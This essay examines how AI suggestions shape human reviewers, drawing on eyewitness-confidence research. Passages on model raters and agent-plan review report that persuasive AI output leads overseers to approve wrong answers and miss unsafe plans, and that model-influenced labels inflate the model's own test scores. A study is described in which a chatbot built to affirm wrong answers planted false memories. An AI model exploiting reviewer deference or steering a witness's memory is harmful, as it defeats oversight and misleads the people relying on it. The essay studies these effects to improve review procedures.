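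| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Everyone who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
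| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On average, students working alone were right about 88% of the time, and students with the assistant about 94%. Students with the assistant also spent 26% less time on each requirement. The accuracy gains were statistically significant for the first three requirements in the table, which involve searching many pages.

Based on its accuracy, the assistant made about 100 wrong recommendations out of roughly 1,400. Students corrected most of them. But on several requirements, they got slightly fewer of the cases it got wrong right than students who had worked alone, so the assistant led some people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. It prevented more mistakes than it caused, because it was usually right and students usually accepted its correct answers.

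Students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference could be chance. But people who compared faces with the help of a very accurate program did much worse than the program alone, because they overruled so many of its correct answers. The quotations may explain the contrast. A student who reads that the last payment was in December 2022 can open the cited page and see the date, but a face examiner has nothing to look up to check a similarity score. Quotations help less when the assistant reports that a document is missing, since the only way to check is to search the file.

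Court staff might rely on the assistant more than the students did. They have less than half as much time, and Hua and colleagues found that people comparing faces relied more on the machine when rushed. Staff also have more experience, which could help them, but the court still has plenty of room to improve. It had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have prevented approval.

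### Raters who check a model's answers

AI companies pay people to rate their models' answers, and they use the ratings to train and test those models. Many answers are now too long or technical for a rater to check without help, so companies give raters an AI assistant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would make having raters pointless.

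In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an assistant's output cause this. They had people judge whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the average rater on 75.1%. But people had most to contribute on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of several raters was right on 71.3%.

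Next, the researchers split raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and each of the other nine saw a different version of the fact-checker's work. The table shows the main results for those 280 sentences, compared with the group that had no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
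| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79%, up from 71%) | No clear change (64%, from 62%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

The full output helped most when it was right and misled people when it was wrong, even though the page warned in several places that the information could be wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters did not always follow the output, since about one rating in seven was wrong even when the full output was right.

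Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. The quotations were leads, in the sense used for the radiologist's X-ray, because raters had to read them before reaching their own verdict. A quotation can still be suggestive because the AI chose it, and a one-sided selection could steer a rater to the wrong answer without stating it. That doesn't seem to have happened often here. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

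The researchers used the AI's verdict on the sentences it was confident about and the majority vote of raters with quotations on the rest. This combination was 91.3% accurate, better than either people or the AI alone. In a later round, after people in the same pool had practised, unaided raters' accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than raters with no help. An assistant tested on beginners may therefore make them less accurate once they have more experience.

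Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern on tasks closer to AI safety, including one in which people judged whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% when they were given three candidate answers from the Sonnet model. The share of unsafe plans they missed therefore rose from about 10% to 19%. They became better at recognising safe plans, so an average of the two results would hide the rise in missed unsafe plans. That rise matters most because somebody might carry out an unsafe plan that reviewers have approved.

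Showing people several answers did not make them good at rejecting the AI's top choice. The answers were in random order and the AI's confidence was hidden. Even so, when the top choice was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying by AI systems and 16% of the time on questions about values. Plausible wording may have revealed the top choice, or the questions may have been hard for both people and the model.

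Another method had Google's Gemini model divide each question into parts, fill in the answers it was confident about and leave the rest to the person. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. On questions Gemini got wrong when tested alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with this method. As with Sonnet, the comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the drop.

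*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a version of AI assistance that passed people the parts the AI was unsure of. It helped them with reading comprehension and factual questions but not at all with detecting deception. The researchers think this was because the AI broke down what the conversations were about instead of focusing on whether anyone in them was being deceptive. An assistant can mislead a reviewer by directing attention to the wrong questions, even if it proposes no wrong answers.

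### Labels that end up agreeing with the model

Some tasks have no correct answer against which to judge a reviewer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied people sorting remarks by theme, which is partly a matter of interpretation. The remarks came from community conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic and in Boston about local problems. The New York remarks had 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines. Five of the 410 participants labelled each remark, and the researchers kept a label if at least three of them chose it.

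Some people worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. On the New York remarks, people working alone chose 40% of the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 suggested, while people who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page displayed them. The share chosen by all five people rose from 8% to as much as 38%, and was highest when the page had already highlighted the suggested labels. The suggestions made people more confident in their work but didn't save time.

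The new labels weren't necessarily worse. GPT-4 may have identified themes that people had overlooked, as the AI judge probably did with some faults in the ads. People with suggestions passed simple comprehension checks as often as people without them. But the suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. Without suggestions, people labelled only 4 of the 200 remarks as basing vaccine decisions on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, that number rose to 19, making it one of the most common reasons for getting vaccinated. A health department could plan a different campaign as a result.

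The clearest harm comes when researchers use the labels to test the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 from 0 to 1, rewarding it for finding the right labels and penalising it for adding wrong ones. It scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. In the same comparison using Llama's suggestions, Meta's Llama model went from 0.44 to 0.79. Both scores rose even though neither model had changed. A fairer test would have scored each model against labels from people who had seen the other's suggestions, since a theme that was really there should raise both models' scores.

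A hypothetical example shows how far this can mislead a company. Suppose model A answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. People who label the questions on their own are right 90% of the time, whether or not A is right. If they see A's answers first, they keep 95% of the right ones and correct half of the wrong ones. A newer model, B, fixes half of A's mistakes and makes no new ones, so it gets 900 right. Assume also that people were no more likely to correct the mistakes B fixes than the others.

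| | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Against labels made without seeing A's answers | 74% | 82% |
| Against labels made after seeing A's answers | 86% | 86% |

Because people make mistakes too, the independent labels make both models look worse than they are, but they still show that B is better. The influenced labels make A look better than it is, and as good as B. If people had corrected fewer than half of A's mistakes, B would have scored lower than A. The company might then decide not to release the better model.

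Training a model on the influenced labels would also teach it many of A's mistakes. These labels are right 86% of the time, only slightly less often than the independent ones, but they repeat 100 of A's 200 mistakes, compared with 20 for the independent labels. A test built from the same kind of influenced labels wouldn't reveal that the model had learned these errors.

Researchers often treat agreement among labellers as a sign that their labels are reliable, which makes sense if the labellers worked separately. If they all saw the same suggestion, their agreement may mostly reflect that suggestion. Similarly, in a Maryland case, several police forces suspected Kimberlee Williams because of one facial recognition search.

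### Four reviewers and one critique

Scientific peer review relies on several experts noticing different things about a paper. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which an AI writes the critique and people rate the paper. ChatGPT wrote a detailed critique, without a score, of one paper that ICLR, a large AI conference, had rejected. Four researchers then rated the paper with the critique in front of them. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, while the conference's four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

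Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored the ratings, pulling them toward a shared starting point. A borderline score is a natural choice after reading a long list of strengths and weaknesses. But this was a single paper with four new raters, and the study didn't measure how they would have rated it without the critique. Two of them never looked at the paper, so the narrow range may only mean that the raters were judging the same short text. They also weren't copying the AI's verdict, since ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 when the researchers asked it for a rating based on its own critique.

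All four found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved the quality of their work. One of the two who read the paper thought it made the quality worse and worried that the critique might be biased.

The narrowing would matter more if many reviewers started from similar AI critiques. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviews were generous and that, across 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did. An editor who receives four reviews written from such critiques has fewer than four independent opinions, even if each reviewer agreed with every word of the critique.

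People don't always change their work when an AI comments on it. Baumann and colleagues describe a trial at ICLR in 2025 in which an AI commented on reviews that people had already written. Most of the reviewers who received comments left their reviews as they were, and 27% changed them. The comments were about the reviews and gave no verdict on the papers, and the 27% figure doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

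### When the reviewer is also a witness

In 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, introduced Draft One, a program that uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. The officer, who was present at the events described, corrects the draft and signs it. This check depends partly on the officer's memory, and reading the draft might change that memory.

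People who receive misleading information after an event often report it later as something they saw, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with "hit" instead. A week later, 32% of the "smashed" group and 14% of the "hit" group remembered seeing broken glass, though there was none in the film.

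Psychologists have disagreed about whether misleading information damages the original memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that it need not, because people who never noticed a detail may just accept the one they are offered. If they are right, careful questioning might still recover what a witness did notice. A jury faces much the same problem either way, because the witness sincerely reports a detail that came from someone else.

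Chatbots can produce the effect too. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a video of a robbery. Some then answered questions from a language-model chatbot, some from a scripted chatbot and some in a written survey, while a control group had no interview. Several questions contained a false detail, such as a mention of the robbers' car when the robbers had arrived on foot. People questioned by the language-model chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and about 1.7 times as many as the survey group. A week later the number had not fallen.

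The researchers wrote the misleading questions and set up the language-model chatbot to agree with people's wrong answers and elaborate on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can distort an account if it asks leading questions and then praises the replies, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot that asks open questions and doesn't comment on the answers. Some of the same researchers found in 2025 that chatbots could also give people false memories of an article by slipping wrong details into a conversation about it. In both experiments, the researchers planted the mistakes deliberately, so the results don't show how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead people by accident.

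The ACLU warned in 2024 that AI drafts of police reports could alter officers' memories, though this danger is still mostly hypothetical. The warning is worth taking seriously because the officer reads a fluent draft soon after the event, and it may fill in details that the officer barely noticed. But an officer who took part in an arrest may remember it better than a volunteer remembers a short film, and can often watch the recording. To test this, researchers could put officers through a staged incident, give some of them drafts with planted mistakes, and check their memories a few weeks later. They would need to measure corrections and memory separately, because an officer in a hurry might sign a draft with a mistake and still remember the event correctly.

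A draft can weaken the evidence even if the officer's memory doesn't change. A report written from memory is a separate account that a court can compare with the recording, while a report drafted from the recording's audio is partly a copy of it. If the software transcribes a suspect's denial as an admission and the officer doesn't notice, the transcript and the signed report will agree, and a prosecutor may count them as two pieces of evidence. Officers also commonly reread their reports before testifying, sometimes months after the event, when they remember little to check them against.

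## What makes people more confident without making them more accurate?

A witness's certainty can change between the police station and the courtroom. Wixted and Wells (2017) recount in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that Jennifer Thompson hesitated over police photographs for nearly five minutes before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." In 1985 she confidently told a jury that he was the man who had raped her. The jury convicted him largely on her word, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

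The police had properly warned her that the man might not be among the photographs. But she later told PBS that after she chose Cotton, they said, "We thought this might be the one." At a live lineup she hesitated again, partly because his hair looked different from the photograph. She picked him, and was hugely relieved when the police told her he was the man she had picked before. By the trial, she told PBS, she was "locked into that". The real rapist, Bobby Poole, had not been in either lineup.

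The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied 161 cases in which DNA evidence overturned a conviction based on a mistaken identification. The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness testimony is unreliable or is it* (2015) reports that more than half of the trials involved a witness who had been unsure at first, as Jennifer Thompson had. Garrett looked only at mistakes, so we can't use his figures to estimate how often an unsure witness is right. But they suggest that a jury learns little from how certain a witness sounds at trial.

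### Telling a witness she was right

The remark to Jennifer Thompson is an example of what psychologists call post-identification feedback, which is information given after a choice that implies the choice was right or wrong. Confidence inflation occurs when such feedback makes people more certain but no more accurate.

*Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022) describes the first experiment on an administrator's feedback, which Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published in 1998. Wells and Bradfield showed 352 people security footage of a gunman entering a Target store, then asked them to pick him out of five photographs. He wasn't in any of them, so everyone picked the wrong man. The experimenter told some participants, "Good. You identified the actual suspect," and told others nothing. A little later, all of them answered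 the sort of questions a witness faces at trial.

People who had heard the remark remembered being more certain when they made their choice. They also remembered having a better view of the gunman and paying closer attention to his face, and they were more willing to testify. The remark can't have improved their view, since they heard it after watching the footage.

Other researchers have repeated this many times. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) combined 20 tests with more than 2,400 participants and found that feedback had large effects on how certain witnesses remembered being, how good a view they remembered having, and how much attention they remembered paying. Effects were smaller on more factual questions, such as how long the culprit was in sight, and when the feedback implied a mistake. A second meta-analysis, by Steblay, Wells and Douglass in 2014,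 covered about 7,000 participants. The National Academies' slides, *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, draw on both and give the effect sizes as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts *d* into a percentage, assuming that the answers follow a normal curve.

| What witnesses rated | *d* | Share of no-feedback witnesses who fall below the average witness with feedback |
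|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the choice | 0.98 | 84% |
| Willingness to testify | 0.98 | 84% |
| Basis for making the choice | 0.90 | 82% |
| Ease of the choice | 0.86 | 81% |
| Quality of the view | 0.58 | 72% |
| Attention to the culprit | 0.48 | 68% |

An average can hide how many mistaken witnesses sound very sure, which is what matters most to a jury. In the 2014 analysis, 6% of mistaken witnesses who got no feedback rated their confidence at 80% or more, compared with 29% of those who were told they were right.

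One remark from a detective makes a witness more confident and also leads her to report a better view and closer attention. Somebody who doubts a confident witness might reasonably ask about her view and attention, as American courts have done. But after such a remark, a juror who treats her confidence and these answers as separate signs of reliability is double-counting.

### Why it works

Wells and Bradfield proposed that people form little memory of how sure they were or how well they could see, and that when someone asks, they work out an answer from what they now know. A witness who believes she picked the right man concludes that she must have seen him well. In support of this, Wells and Bradfield found in 1999 that feedback had little effect on witnesses who had first spent three minutes thinking privately about their certainty, view and attention.

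If that is right, a delay should help too, because it gives witnesses time to think. *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) tested this with 253 students who had all picked the wrong man. Some got feedback at once and others two days later. Unexpectedly, the delayed feedback distorted their answers just as much. Perhaps people don't think about how good their view was unless somebody asks them to. Feedback given at once also still distorted the answers of students who were questioned two days later.

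The effect occurs in witnesses to real crimes as well as in students. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* (Wright and Skagerberg, 2007) studied 134 such witnesses at a British identification suite. They answered questions about their memory before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect or a filler. Their earlier answers helped distinguish those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler, and learning the result affected what they reported.

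A witness can receive feedback without the police saying anything. Lebensfeld and Smalarz review experiments in which witnesses became more certain after hearing that another witness had picked the same person, after answering the same questions several times, and after being told to prepare for a hostile cross-examination. In one experiment, administrators who knew who the suspect was were far more likely to smile when the witness picked him than administrators who didn't know. A witness can also infer that she was right from the prosecutor's request that she testify.

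People don't seem to discount feedback much when it comes from a poor source. In *When Snitches Corroborate*, witnesses to a staged crime picked someone from a lineup that didn't include the culprit. Two days later they learned of supposed evidence against the person they had picked. An informant's word raised their confidence as much as the suspect's confession did, although informants often have something to gain by helping the police.

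### Who is most affected?

In 2026, Bell and colleagues added confidence to the formal model they use to separate recognition from guessing in lineups. Their 1,565 participants watched a video of four football fans attacking a rival supporter, then viewed a lineup of six people for each attacker. Two of the four lineups did not include the attacker. After each answer, participants saw a randomly chosen message, either congratulating them and saying that their answer matched most people's, or saying that most people had answered differently. They then rated their confidence, and the researchers counted anything above 70% as high.

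| Participant's answer | High confidence after "most people disagreed" | High confidence after "most people agreed" |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the culprit | 39% | 60% |
| Picked the innocent suspect | 18% | 50% |
| Picked a filler when the culprit was absent | 11% | 35% |
| Rightly picked nobody | 18% | 46% |
| Wrongly picked nobody | 15% | 44% |

Compared with a message of disagreement, a message of agreement made witnesses who had picked the culprit about one and a half times as likely to be highly confident, and those who had picked an innocent suspect nearly three times as likely. As a result, high confidence became a worse guide to accuracy. After disagreement, 87% of highly confident identifications of a suspect were correct, compared with 76% of all identifications of a suspect. After agreement, the figures were 77% and 74%, so a witness's high confidence was almost no help in judging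 whether the identification was correct.

The model helps to explain why. Participants with a real memory to draw on relied less on the computer's message. When they had truly detected that the culprit was present or absent, high confidence was 72% as common after the discouraging message as after the encouraging one. When participants had guessed that someone was the culprit, it was only 24% as common.

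The messages had no measurable effect on the processes that produced the choices. The estimated chance of detecting the culprit was 30% with either message, and the estimated guessing rate was 54% with one and 56% with the other. The message appeared after the choice and couldn't have influenced it, so this was more of a test of the model than a finding about people. The experiment also had no group without a message, so we can't tell how much of the gap in confidence comes from encouragement and how much from discouragement.

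Wells and Bradfield asked people how certain they *had been*, so nothing they learned later could be a good reason to change their answer. Bell and colleagues told people what most others had answered, then asked how confident they *were*. If the message had been true, it would have been a fairly good reason for them to change their minds.

### Is the first statement of confidence reliable?

Wixted and Wells argue that a witness's confidence is good evidence of accuracy under what they call pristine conditions: a first test of the witness's memory, a fair lineup, an administrator who can't influence the choice, and a statement of confidence taken immediately. In laboratory studies and police field studies that met these conditions, confidence was strongly related to accuracy, and highly confident picks of the suspect were very accurate. Psychologists had long told courts that confidence was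 a poor guide to accuracy, and Wixted and Wells argue that following this advice meant ignoring some of the best evidence a lineup can provide.

Wixted and Wells give a witness's initial doubt as much weight as her initial confidence. If she hesitates when she picks the suspect, perhaps because he doesn't match her memory very well, they think her hesitation should outweigh favorable circumstances such as a long, well-lit look at a culprit of her own race and a lineup held soon afterward. A jury told to ignore confidence might find those circumstances convincing. They argue that a low-confidence choice is error-prone whether or not the police ran the lineup well. On this view, the legal system made the key mistake in Cotton's case by ignoring the doubt Jennifer Thompson had expressed to the police at the start.

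Part of the older pessimism came from low correlations between confidence and accuracy. A brief that the American Psychological Association filed in 2014 cited average correlations between zero and 0.29. Highly confident witnesses can still be very accurate when the correlation is that low. Suppose witnesses make 100 suspect picks, of which ten are highly confident and all correct, while 54 of the other 90 are correct. The correlation between high confidence and accuracy is only 0.25, because so few of the witnesses are highly confident.

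The same brief cited a study in which as many as 40% of the witnesses who picked someone were wrong but 90% to 100% confident. Wixted and Wells reply that such findings are valid only as warnings about poor procedures or later statements.

Their conclusion is now influential but still disputed. Laura Mickes, a psychologist who sides with them, complained in BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* that opinion had moved too far towards Elizabeth Loftus, to the point where no memory counted as reliable. Loftus says that in court she tries to replace jurors' myths about memory with scientific evidence. Bell and colleagues list Shari Berkowitz, Steven Frenda, Laura Smalarz and others among those who have since debated how strong the relationship between confidence and accuracy is and when it holds.

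Police seldom meet the conditions. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) cites a 2013 survey of American police agencies, which found that only 31% used double-blind lineups. A jury that hears a witness was certain from the start also needs to know whether the officer beside her had smiled just before she said so.

Smalarz also pointed out in 2021 that things the police don't control can bias a witness toward a particular suspect. For example, a witness may confidently pick an innocent lookalike found by a facial recognition search, even on a first test that the police have run perfectly. The strength of the evidence against the suspect before the test also matters. If a highly confident pick has a likelihood ratio of 20, it is right 95% of the time when half of suspects are guilty and 69% of the time when one in ten is.

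There is reason to trust a witness's first identification test more than later ones. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) describes three ways a second lineup can go wrong. The suspect may look familiar only because the witness saw him in the earlier test, an effect called transference. The witness may also guess from the suspect's reappearance that the police think he is guilty. Finally, people tend to stick to an earlier choice. In one study, 88% of those who picked a suspect at a showup picked him again from a lineup, whether or not he was guilty. Ronald Cotton was the only man in both of Jennifer Thompson's lineups, so all three effects could have influenced her.

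Seeing an innocent person's face in an earlier lineup can also lead witnesses to miss the culprit. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, 76% of witnesses picked the culprit from a second lineup of new faces, but only 42% did when one of the fillers had also been in the first lineup.

Lin and colleagues tried to remove two of the three problems by showing witnesses an identical lineup twice, usually several days apart, so that every face was equally familiar. The 1,474 people who completed the two online experiments still showed signs of misplaced familiarity and of commitment to their first choice, but their highly confident choices remained highly accurate on the second test. This suggests that repeated tests aren't always worthless, though it doesn't justify the usual police practice, in which only the suspect appears twice and a detective may have congratulated the witness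 in between.

Earlier studies had mixed results on whether repetition alone inflates confidence. In one, people who picked the suspect twice were more confident the second time, but in another, confidence did not change.

### Can cross-examination repair the damage?

A defence lawyer can ask a witness whether anybody told her she had picked the right man. Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested whether asking helps. They filmed 128 students testifying about a simulated crime, half of whom had identified the right man and half the wrong one. Half of the students had also heard "Good job! You got the guy." A cross-examiner asked all of them about feedback, and pressed those who had received it on how it might have changed their answers. Another 128 people each watched four of the witnesses and decided whether to believe them. Half of the viewers saw the cross-examination.

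| Viewers who believed the witness | Accurate, no feedback | Mistaken, no feedback | Accurate, feedback | Mistaken, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cross-examination | 66% | 36% | 64% | 53% |
| With cross-examination | 75% | 30% | 72% | 61% |

Under cross-examination, every witness who had received feedback admitted it, and 92% eventually conceded that it might have influenced them. Viewers still believed them, and believed the mistaken ones slightly more often after cross-examination, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

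Part of the problem is that witnesses don't know how much feedback has affected them. Feedback inflated certainty just as much in witnesses who denied its effect as in those who admitted it. The admissions may also have meant little to viewers because they didn't know how much one remark can affect a witness's certainty. And these witnesses testified within minutes, when they could still remember the remark, whereas a real witness may be asked about it years later.

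Cross-examination is better suited to exposing lies than honest mistakes. In a 1979 experiment, aggressive questioning did help viewers tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, but nobody had manipulated the witnesses' confidence beforehand.

Smalarz tried a different remedy in her dissertation. She filmed some witnesses answering questions about how certain they were and how good their view had been, before they got any feedback, and later showed the film to some of the people judging their testimony. The film made no clear difference. But in that study, unlike the earlier ones, feedback hadn't impaired people's ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, so the film had little to correct.

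### Does an AI's agreement act as feedback?

A reviewer who gives an answer and then learns that an AI agrees is like a witness who hears "Good" after identifying a suspect. The main difference is that the AI's agreement may be evidence that the answer is correct. If the AI is accurate and independent, the reviewer is right to become more confident, and her confidence is inflated only if it rises more than the agreement justifies.

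How much confidence it justifies depends on how the two sets of errors are related. Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right.

| The AI | Questions on which they agree | Reviewer's accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, with errors unrelated to the reviewer's | 620 | 90% |
| 80% accurate, but repeats half of the reviewer's errors | 800 | 81% |
| Sees the reviewer's answer and always agrees | 1,000 | 70% |

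A reviewer who feels 90% sure whenever the AI agrees with her has the right level of confidence in the first case. She is overconfident by nine points in the second and by twenty in the third, although she sees the same message each time. The third case is an extreme version of what can happen when a doctor tells a language model the suspected diagnosis before asking for its opinion.

There is little evidence on whether real reviewers make this mistake. To find out, researchers need to measure confidence and accuracy separately, before and after people see the AI's answer. The closest experiments do only part of this. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, a language model's suggestions made people more confident in their labels, but without correct answers nobody can tell whether the extra confidence was justified. Hua and colleagues counted how often people switched to a facial recognition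 system's answer, but that count doesn't measure how confident the people who didn't switch became.

The lineup research still gives some reason to expect inflated confidence among reviewers. In Bell and colleagues' experiment, the encouraging message was about agreement and came from a computer, and it had the most effect on people who were guessing. If reviewers respond in the same way, an AI's agreement will raise their confidence most on hard questions, where their own grounds are weakest and the AI is also more likely to be wrong. Having to defend an approval to a manager could add to this, because the reviewer may rehearse the reasons for it, much like a witness preparing for cross-examination.

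A reviewer's main advantage over a witness is that she can go back to the original material. Inflated confidence may also make her less likely to do so, since someone who has just become more certain has less reason to look again.

A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Reviewers would answer a question and rate their certainty. The researchers would then tell some that the AI agreed, some that it disagreed, and others nothing, regardless of the AI's actual answer. Asking reviewers how sure they were now would show whether they gave the AI a sensible amount of weight. Asking how sure they had been at first would test for the distortion that Wells and Bradfield found, because hearing the AI's answer can't change how sure they were before they heard it. The researchers could compare what reviewers remembered with their original ratings.

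### When the AI reports its own confidence

Like an eyewitness, an AI can also express confidence in its answers. Many systems attach a score or percentage to each answer, and a language model will give one if asked. The number is more useful if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. But calibration isn't enough, because a model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores don't help a reviewer decide which answers to check.

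A model's confidence can be informative in the way Wixted and Wells describe for witnesses. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested was right on about 60% of the sentences where it was least confident. The published totals imply that it was right on about 92% of the rest.

The fact-checker's full output still misled raters when it was wrong, even with its confidence displayed. A fluent argument can make a wrong answer seem better founded than it is, and a percentage beside it doesn't show which step of the argument is faulty.

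A high score can also accompany the mistakes that people are worst at catching. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues found in 2026 that people accepted 21% of the false matches that facial recognition programs made at a strict setting, which lets through only pairs with very high similarity scores, and 8.5% of those made at a looser setting. The participants saw no scores. They accepted more of the high-scoring mistakes because the faces looked more alike. A reviewer who could also see the score would have a second reason to accept the wrong person.

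People punish misplaced confidence when they discover it. In the two experiments of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it than if they had been unsure, and after an error the less confident witness could seem more credible. Reviewers would benefit from judging an AI that is often confidently wrong in the same way, but they would have to find out about its errors, and a reviewer who approves a wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong.

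AI may also help people judge how much to believe an eyewitness. People tend to believe a confident witness less when the witness says "I remember his eyes" than when the witness says "I remember him", which psychologists call the featural justification effect. In *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications*, Kelso, Grabman and colleagues (2024) asked 1,010 people to rate how likely such witnesses were to be right. Some had no help, while others saw an AI's estimate alone, with a graphical explanation, or in a format meant to make them think before relying on it.

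The AI's help removed the bias among people who considered it very useful, but the bias was as strong as ever among those who distrusted it. Participants formed their own opinions of the AI, so this doesn't prove that more trust would help the rest. People who were already inclined to follow the estimates may have called them useful for that reason.

All the witnesses in the study were highly confident and correct, and the AI's estimates ranged only from 63% to 86%. Giving more credit to the witness who mentioned the eyes therefore always made people's judgments more accurate. The experiment couldn't show whether the AI would also have led people to believe a confident witness who was wrong.

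The second experiment in Kelso's (2024) master's thesis, *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications*, included mistaken witnesses. Without help, people could tell correct identifications from incorrect ones to some extent. The AI improved this ability when witnesses had mentioned a feature or said that they recognised the man, but it made little difference when they had said only that he looked familiar.

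## Should reviewers record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer?

A witness's first statement of confidence is better evidence than later ones because she makes it before anyone can tell her she was right. A reviewer can preserve the same kind of evidence by recording an unaided judgment before seeing the AI's answer. If the case is important enough, a second person can do a blind review, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. This copies the double-blind lineup. A permanent record of first judgments and later changes serves the same purpose as the lineup video, which shows that a witness hesitated even if everyone has forgotten it by the trial.

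If a reviewer records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, someone else can weigh the two against each other, even if the reviewer later switches to the AI's. It is less clear whether people who answer first also reach better final answers.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have worked out this kind of procedure in the most detail. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. According to *Biased and Biasing*, a 2025 article by Itiel Dror, government investigators found that circular reasoning contributed to the error. In circular reasoning, features of the suspect's clear print help an examiner "find" the same features in the smudged one. Dror writes that the FBI's laboratory moved towards a more linear method partly in response.

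In 2008 Dan Krane and ten colleagues proposed sequential unmasking for DNA evidence. The analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's, and may change that interpretation afterwards as long as they document the change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this left too much freedom, because documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, has four steps:

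1. The examiner studies the crime-scene material alone and records what it shows.
2. The examiner states how confident they are in that analysis, for instance by marking parts of it green, yellow or red.
3. The examiner sees the suspect's sample, as late as possible, and makes the comparison.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis within set limits, and documents every change.

Dror and colleagues suggest several limits on changing the first analysis. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the analysis but not delete from it. It could also tie the limit to the examiner's confidence. Changing a judgment they had called tentative is easy to justify, but if they want to change one they had called certain, the laboratory could ask another examiner for a blind review or forbid the change. The confidence ratings are useful even before the comparison, because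 many doubtful ratings are a sign that the material is poor.

Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded form in 2021, known as LSU-E, which covers expert decisions more generally. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains, experts receive only information relevant to their task, and they form an opinion from the actual evidence before receiving anything else. They then receive the rest in order, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a pathologist examines the body first, and a detective watches the camera footage before reading witness statements. These criteria can conflict. A suspect's fingerprint is both highly relevant and highly biasing, so someone has to judge the order. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers laboratories a worksheet for this.

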